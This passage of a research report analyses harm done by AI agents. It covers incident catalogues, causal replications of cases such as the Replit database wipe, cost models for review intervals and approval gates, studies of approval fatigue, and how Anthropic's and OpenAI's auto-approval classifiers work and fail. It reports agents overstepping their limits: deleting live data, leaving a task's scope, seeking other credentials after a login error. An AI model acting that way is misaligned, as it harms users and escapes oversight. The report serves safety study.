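These percentages describe reported cases, not how often agents fail. A case enters such a study only if someone notices the damage, thinks it worth describing and posts it where researchers look. A user who restores a file from Git in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the 40% probably overstates how often agents' mistakes with files are permanent. Unnoticed damage is missing too, so users may well catch a smaller share of the damage than the 83% suggests. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, but without usage figures for each product, nobody can tell whether it is more dangerous or just more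 widely used.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone has shown only that the harm is possible. The Replit deletion is an example of realised harm. EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability, because researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data, but nobody has documented a customer who was harmed by it.

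| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, and almost none of those involve a victim. Counting every record as an incident would greatly distort the picture of what agents have destroyed.

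The totals also depend on who publishes the records. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. The share rises to 31% when Kumar and colleagues exclude records from one prolific security website, and to 40% when they exclude the ten largest sources.

The registry can't be used to measure how much autonomy adds to the risk, because it doesn't count the agents that ran without incident. Among the same 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which seldom have victims at any level of autonomy. Nearly every record of a safety failure without an attacker involves realised harm, whatever the level. How much of the harm was irreversible is also unclear, because the sources rarely include that information.

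A public report can also be wrong about what caused the damage. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributed the loss of a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* to an agent with access to the production server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reported TV4's denial. The season needed a complete re-edit, and TV4 postponed the premiere until 2027.

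TV4 was investigating its own loss, so its finding is not independent. Still, the original story is not good evidence against agents, and because the backup failed, the deletion would have done as much damage whether a person or an agent made it.

### Testing the reported causes

Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI project is the most direct attempt so far to check whether such reports give the right causes. The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted the other two, including the Swedish case.

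Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for testing, meaning that an action the agent chose had caused the harm and a test would not require training a model. AI models from different companies did most of the searching and labelling. One of the human researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the labels for attacker and cause in all of them.

Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in the real world. Most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated or events in companies' own evaluations. Of the 72, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The most common causes were:

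- a wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount (23 cases);
- unchecked authority, where the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit (21);
- goal overreach, where the agent left the scope of its task (10);
- disregard of an explicit instruction (7).

The share of accidents in ROGUE-AI, 86%, depends heavily on what the catalogue counts. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 34 of the 81 realised harms in which a generative system acted were accidents, and 44 were attacks in the wild. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious and counted ten attack campaigns separately, which may explain part of the difference. Accidents make up a large part of the recorded harm in both catalogues, but most of it only in ROGUE-AI.

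To test a report, Wang and colleagues build two offline versions of the same situation. One contains the hazard that the report blames. The other, the matched control, has the same task but lacks the hazard. They run a model several times in each version, and a program checks the final state of the files, databases or accounts to decide whether harm occurred. For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is

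τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

which is the probability of harm with the hazard in place minus the probability without it. The "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves and don't just observe where it happens to occur.

In the Replit version, the user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's test suite recreates a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database. This suggests that the shared database caused the loss, although GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 runs.

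Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents, and 106 of them have at least one control. They ran five models three times in each version:

| Model | Runs with harm, hazard present | Runs with harm, controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

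GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, so the hazard accounts for almost all the harm. Each replication contains a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm, so these results don't mean that agents destroy something in a fifth of ordinary tasks.

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explain 2%. On the 63 replications that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could run, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

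Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but the five models in the table reproduced 57 of the 108, or 53%. The rest of the 89% came from older or weaker models and from replications that the researchers revised after a first failure. For example, a small Llama model repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000 that none of the five current models made. Some of the famous accidents may therefore be less likely with current models, though a replication can also fail because the public report omits the conversation that led up to the harm.

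Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simple loop they wrote themselves, but they also ran ten of the destructive cases in two commercial harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. The agent caused harm in 3 of 30 runs in each harness, and all six harmful runs came from the same case. In that case, the agent was asked to reorganise files whose contents Apple's iCloud had moved online, leaving empty placeholders on the computer. It copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. In the Replit case, the agent asked for permission in both harnesses and did no harm.

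### Warnings about the hazard

Wang and colleagues then looked for changes that would have prevented the harm. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which the model had caused harm in at least two of its three runs. They changed one thing at a time and ran each altered version three to five times per model. Some changes couldn't be made in every replication, since not all replications have a rule to repeat or a safe alternative.

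| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note after each tool output, of the same length as the warning but silent about the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A warning that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
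| A safe way to do the task exists | 67% to 100% |
| The user's request names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit case, the agent learns from the full warning that the tests drop the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the consequence accounted for most of the reduction in harm, since harm was still at 58% with the bare fact alone. The comparison with the neutral note rules out the possibility that any extra text would have made the agents more careful.

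Repeating the rule helped much less than giving the full warning. This makes sense if the agent doesn't connect the rule with what it is about to do. An agent that knows about a code freeze but sees running the tests as harmless has no reason to think the freeze applies.

The experiment's weakness is that its designers already knew the hazard. Anyone who knows enough to write a warning that the tests share a database might instead give the tests another database. Warnings look more practical where the service behind the tool already has the information. For instance, Railway's system could have returned a message to the PocketOS request saying that the volume held a live database, and waited for a second request.

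Wang and colleagues also stopped 208 harmful runs just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with and without a single change. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure in the task, did so in 63 runs. A warning, whether early or immediately before the step, did so in 53 runs, and they conclude that the agent had never seen the hazard in these runs. The groups overlap. Only 14 runs were slips that the model seldom repeated.

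They also tried requiring confirmation from a simulated user who approved only what the task called for. No model caused harm in its 27 runs with this safeguard. The simulated user never got tired or misread a request, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how well approval can work than to a forecast of how well it would work in practice. The safeguard also hindered GPT-5.6-luna, which finished the task in only 7 of its 27 runs.

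DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept choosing the harmful step in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of its 49, despite a warning in the last thing each model read before acting.

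## How often to check, and when a check must come first

Requiring confirmation prevented all harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, but their simulated user had unlimited time. A real person's attention costs money, and an agent that asks about every step saves its user little work. How often a person should check depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much work each mistake spoils before someone finds it. When a mistake can't be undone, whether someone checks the action beforehand matters more than how often they check.

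### A model of the review interval

Suppose a person reviews an agent's work after every n steps. The following figures are only an illustration:

- Each review costs C = $10.
- The agent makes recoverable mistakes at a rate of r = 0.01 per step, or one in 100 steps.
- Each later step that builds on a mistake costs w = $0.50 to redo.

Reviews cost C/n per step. A mistake can fall anywhere between two reviews, so on average about n/2 steps follow it before the next one, and redoing them costs wn/2. Since mistakes arise at rate r, rework costs rwn/2 per step. The total cost per step is

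C/n + rwn/2.

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

n = √(2C/(rw)).

With these figures, n is √4,000, or about 63 steps, and the total cost is about $0.32 per step. Reviewing every 10 steps would raise it to just over $1, and reviewing every 500 would raise it to $1.27. The exact interval isn't critical, since halving or doubling the 63 steps raises the cost by only 25%. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes needs reviews half as often.

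The cost C includes more than the reviewer's wages. *LHAW* (2026), a set of agent tasks with missing instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking a person: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too often.

### Young's formula

Engineers faced the same problem with computers that crash. A long computation can save its state periodically, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. In 1974, J. W. Young derived the best interval between saves, T = √(2·T_f·T_s), where T_f is the average time between failures and T_s is the time a save takes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation, using "checkpoint" to mean a saved state. Between two failures, the computer spends (T_f/T)·T_s on saving and loses T/2 of work on average, and Young's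 interval minimizes the sum. If the computer fails once an hour and a save takes one second, it should save every 1.41 minutes.

The agent formula is Young's formula in different units. The agent's mistakes are 100 steps apart on average, and a review takes as much work as redoing 20 steps, so the interval is √(2 × 100 × 20), which is again about 63 steps.

*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the approximation is valid only when the time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes. Here the ratio is just five to one, so 63 is a rough figure. An agent's mistake also differs from a crash because it can go unnoticed until the review, and the reviewer may not be able to tell where it began. Changing the assumptions moves the best interval considerably:

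| Assumption | Best interval |
|---|---|
| The simple formula | 63 steps |
| If two mistakes fall between reviews, the agent redoes the shared later steps only once | 82 steps |
| The reviewer can't locate the mistake, so the agent redoes the whole stretch until it passes | 36 steps |
| Only $2 of the review cost is fixed, and the rest is reading time that grows with the number of steps | 28 steps |

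The 36 comes from an exact formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The last row matters most for human reviewers, because reading 60 steps takes longer than reading six. Checking less often means fewer interruptions but the same amount of reading. If interruptions had no downside, the reviewer should check every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which each result feeds the next. The model got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they measured, those with the lowest total calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as they had predicted. When a check counts as 16 calls, the exact formula gives about 12 steps, so the doubling partly reflects the few intervals they compared. The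 test supports the formula's math, but it used tasks with clear right answers and a checker that, unlike human reviewers, made no mistakes.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model with people. The model places checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming work, finding and correcting mistakes, and redoing later steps. In a study with 48 participants, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. These results show that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not that the model's timing is better than, say, a check every five steps.

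### Misunderstandings come early

The simple model spaces checks evenly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this when all steps are alike and the aim is to trace a failure to the step that caused it. In a test with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the other schedules.

But an agent's steps are seldom alike. If it misunderstands the goal, the mistake is there from the first step and everything afterwards builds on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it partway through the run. Their clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool use, where they counted a success if at least one of three attempts worked:

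| When the missing information arrived | Success, goal missing | Success, input missing |
|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An input here is something like the source of the data. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but the steep early fall for goals is hard to dismiss. Gulati and colleagues also conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their results contradict this for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where supplying a missing rule after 90% of the run still raised success from 56% to 68%.

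This suggests that the shop should define "inactive" before the agent runs its first query. Later reviews can be further apart, because they are mostly for catching mistakes in how the agent carries out the task.

### What irreversible mistakes change

Now suppose the agent also makes irreversible mistakes at a rate of q per step, each with a loss of L. The cost per step becomes

C/n + rwn/2 + qL.

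The new term doesn't contain n, so the best interval is still 63 steps. If q is one in 100,000 and L is $100,000, irreversible mistakes cost $1 per step on average, about three times as much as reviews and rework combined. Reviewing after every step would cost $10 per step and wouldn't reduce that $1 loss, because each review would come after the damage. Only a measure that takes effect before the action, such as an approval gate, can reduce the loss.

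This conclusion assumes that each irreversible mistake stands alone and does all its damage at once. That isn't always so.

An agent may repeat a harmful action, such as emailing customers one at a time from a wrong list. A review can't recall the emails already sent, but it can stop the rest. If such a series starts at a rate of s per step and each further step adds a loss of m, the average loss is smn/2 per step. This grows in proportion to n, as the cost of rework does, so the best interval becomes √(2C/(rw + sm)). With s at one in 1,000 and m at $20, the interval drops from 63 steps to 28.

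A review can also correct a misunderstanding before it leads to an irreversible step. The shop's faulty query comes three steps before the deletion, and a review in between could save the 38 subscribers' records. But a fixed schedule would probably miss that gap. If reviews come every 63 steps, the chance that one falls in the gap is 3 in 63, or about 5%. The harness should therefore require a check whenever a deletion is next, however many steps have passed since the last check.

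*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that approving every action becomes impossible as agents' tasks grow longer. It recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### When a gate is worth its cost

An approval gate is worth having for an action if

p × k × L > c + b,

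where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, k is the gate's catch rate, L is the loss, c is the cost of the check, and b is the average cost per action of wrongly blocking good ones.

An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected loss of $100. Anthropic measured catch rates of 13.6% for human testers and 89% for its auto mode classifier. At those rates, a human check would save $13.60 per action and the classifier would save $89. If the human check costs $2 and wrongful blocks add $1, it saves more than it costs but still leaves $86.40 of the expected loss in place.

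Gates can also be combined, but the second can only catch mistakes the first one misses. If a person caught 13.6% of the mistakes the classifier missed, the extra check would save about $1.50 per action, which is less than it costs. For an edit to a settings file with a possible loss of $20, even the classifier would save less than two cents.

A 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 counts the same in these averages as a certain loss of $100. A small shop that couldn't survive the larger loss should be willing to pay more for a gate than the amount the formula gives.

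The share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches can also fall as the gate sends more actions for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 10, 25 or 50 approvals and then gets steadily worse. Safety was greatest when the gate sent 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer. When the reviewer's capacity was 50 approvals, 22% of dangerous actions got through at the best setting and 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people tire. The best rates also depend on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best rate would probably be much lower. Requesting approval for a trivial edit can therefore make the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous deletion that follows.

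In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested checks placed only before irreversible actions, using agents in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final completion call, a supervising model could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. The test had 87 runs, 62 of them heading for failure. Canale and Soulis replayed each run from the replaced action, with and without the replacement, and compared the success rates. The five supervising models raised the success rate by 18 to 29 percentage points, after subtracting five points per intervention. They intervened needlessly in 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, with almost no effect on the outcome.

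That is encouraging, but 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure, and the share should be far lower in ordinary use. Under the same scoring, and if needless interventions do no harm beyond the penalty, the best supervisor would break even when about 1% of runs are heading for failure, and the one with the most false alarms at about 5%. The penalty also doesn't account for the checks themselves, which averaged 17 per run.

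### Questions from the agent

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to an agent's own questions. The agent asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking. It estimates how well its best action would turn out if it acted now. It then makes the same estimate for each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of asking is the average minus the first estimate. In tests with two older models, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

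The rule did less well in a later test. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scored how much attention agents demanded from users in customer-service tasks, giving more weight to unclear and unnecessary questions. Agents using an adapted version of the rule scored 30.7, slightly worse than the 29.5 of agents that could ask freely. A plain limit of one to three questions cut the demand on attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. The rule may have done worse because models estimate the value of an answer badly. It also can't help with a problem the agent hasn't thought of. If the shop's agent doesn't know that yearly subscriptions exist, it will see no value in asking about them.

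Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from the limit on questions. An agent can therefore limit its optional questions and still require confirmation before every irreversible action. The limit may even make these confirmations more effective by leaving the user less tired.

### The value of waiting

A gate requires a decision now, but sometimes the information needed to make it doesn't exist yet. Economists have studied this problem in decisions that can be delayed but not undone, such as building on wild land. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to Henry (1974).

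Suppose deleting some old data would save a company $1,000, but there is a 0.5% chance that someone will need the data and the company will lose $100,000. On average, deleting now gains the company $1,000 − $500 = $500, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours deletion.

The company could instead archive the data for $50 until it knows whether anyone needs them. In 99.5% of cases nobody does, and the company deletes the data and saves $1,000. In the other 0.5% it keeps them and loses nothing. Archiving is worth 0.995 × $1,000 − $50 = $945 on average, or $445 more than deleting now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of keeping the option open. Here the value of learning is $495, and subtracting the $50 archive fee gives a net value of $445.

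Even a perfectly attentive reviewer could not match this result on the day of the deletion if nobody knew yet whether the data would be needed. An agent could wait by disabling the shop's 412 accounts for a month before deleting them, so that subscribers who can't log in have time to complain. Railway's 48-hour delay for deleted volumes works on the same principle.

Waiting is worth paying for only if the company will learn something in time. If nobody would discover the need until after the archive expired, the $50 would be wasted. If the $50 were a monthly fee, waiting would stop being worthwhile after nine months, because the tenth payment would bring the total to $500, more than the $495 the information is worth. Delay can also do harm, for example when an agent has to warn customers about a fraud in progress.

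## Approval before an action, by people and by classifiers

An approval gate prevents an irreversible mistake only if the reviewer recognises the mistake. Most products rely on their users to do this. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. Anthropic and OpenAI now also let an AI model approve actions in the user's place. Such a model doesn't tire, but it often lacks the same information that the user lacks.

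### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows the command that the agent wants to run and leaves the reader to work out what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what `make clean` deletes. The command deletes only the build folder in one of the paper's two example projects, but deletes the source code and the version history in the other. A prompt that shows only the command looks the same for both projects.

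A very short command can hide just as much, because someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports of misused file access. In 80 reports, some of which were also among those 31, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

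The shop's deletion command shows that it removes 412 records, but it doesn't show that 38 of the customer numbers belong to yearly subscribers or whether the shop has a backup. The employee would have to look up both.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people review approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

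The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, rather than the 13.6% assumed in the earlier example of two combined gates. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6% of the commands.

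The testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap. If hurried testers got through more prompts, they may account for part of the drop. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

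Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. People might read a command more carefully if it targeted their own live database, though knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the harmful ones.

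### Why people approve

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it may seem, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. A rejected plan need not be dangerous, since the user may just want a different approach. But the higher rate shows that people engage with plans, probably because a plan comes once per task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what they want done.

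In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read and approved each request by hand said, "This really is exhausting."

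About 77% of the practitioners said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69% are less willing to permit deletions than other actions. This is sensible, but it works only if the person approving can tell that a command deletes something, and it may not be obvious that `make clean` could delete source code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may have clicked out of habit or under deadline pressure.

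*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the result gives little reason to think that warning people is enough.

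Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports. People probably overestimate how carefully they review, so the true share of attentive reviewers may be lower than reported.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of deciding on each action separately, they could instead decide once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and some spending. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

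Yan compared three designs. In the first, the participant approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, the participant started by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

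| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules that participants wrote themselves gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second design, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably shorten the total time, because writing them took time.

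The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

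Fatigue alone can't explain these approvals, since this group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Selection explains some of the 66.8%, because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts. It can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall. Participants may have felt that they had already been careful by writing the rules, but Yan's design can't test that.

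Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. Approving the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet is harder to excuse, yet 35%, 36% and 59% of those asked did so in the three designs.

When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they blocked far more overreach than Anthropic's testers did, 59.6% compared with 13.6%. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad action among dozens. How often people catch bad actions seems to depend heavily on the prompt and on how rare those actions are, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a fixed rate.

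The study is also limited because it covered a single simulated day with nothing at stake, and because Yan later recruited extra participants for the third design only. The pattern was the same in the original randomised group, although only 16 people in it had written rules.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Anthropic has described the process in some detail:

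1. The harness applies fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a "deny" rule still blocks an action and an explicit "ask" rule still prompts the user before the classifier is involved. Tools that only read or search run without review. In the March 2026 design, so did edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those through version control. The harness ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
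2. A fast filter looks at everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This second look exists to release harmless actions that the filter stopped.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

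The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, since they might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tools' outputs, since they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

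The classifier's instructions include more than 20 rules about what to block, including irreversible destruction, sending data outside and changing shared systems. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation. It should also stop an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did.

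The classifier would be less help with the shop's 38 subscribers. It might block the deletion because the employee never named the records, but it has no access to the subscription table, so it couldn't distinguish a correct list of 412 customers from the faulty one. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts of this kind for code, such as whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

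OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and requests approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who reviews these requests but doesn't change the limits. According to OpenAI, the reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says it can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. According to figures cited in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article about configuring Codex, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and approved 99.1% of all requests.

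### Early error rates and mistaken consent

In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates for an earlier version of its classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of overeager actions that were missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real ones.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

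Even a wrongful block rate of 0.4% can make most blocks mistakes when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable because the agent can normally make another attempt after a block without interrupting the user.

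In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the version history on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

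A request can authorise a goal without authorising every way to reach it. The shop's employee asked the agent to clear out customers. That request certainly covers some deletions, but it may not cover permanent deletion without a backup, which the employee may not have thought about.

Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. When it announced the 13.6% figure in August, it still advised users to review changes to important live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer is much more careful than the average tester.

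### Manual approval and auto mode in real use

Anthropic also compared the two methods on real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm means damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

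These are shares of flagged sessions, which can mislead. Suppose that in each mode, six of 10,000 sessions involve serious harm and the safety system flags all six. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

The users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice kept manual approval for work on important live systems, where serious harm is most likely. That choice would make manual approval look worse than it is.

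The grading is also a problem because the grader had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which is the same judgement the classifier tends to get wrong. If both models treat a vague request as consent, the count will miss harm that the classifier allowed. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little evidence beyond the controlled test.

### Independent tests with vague requests

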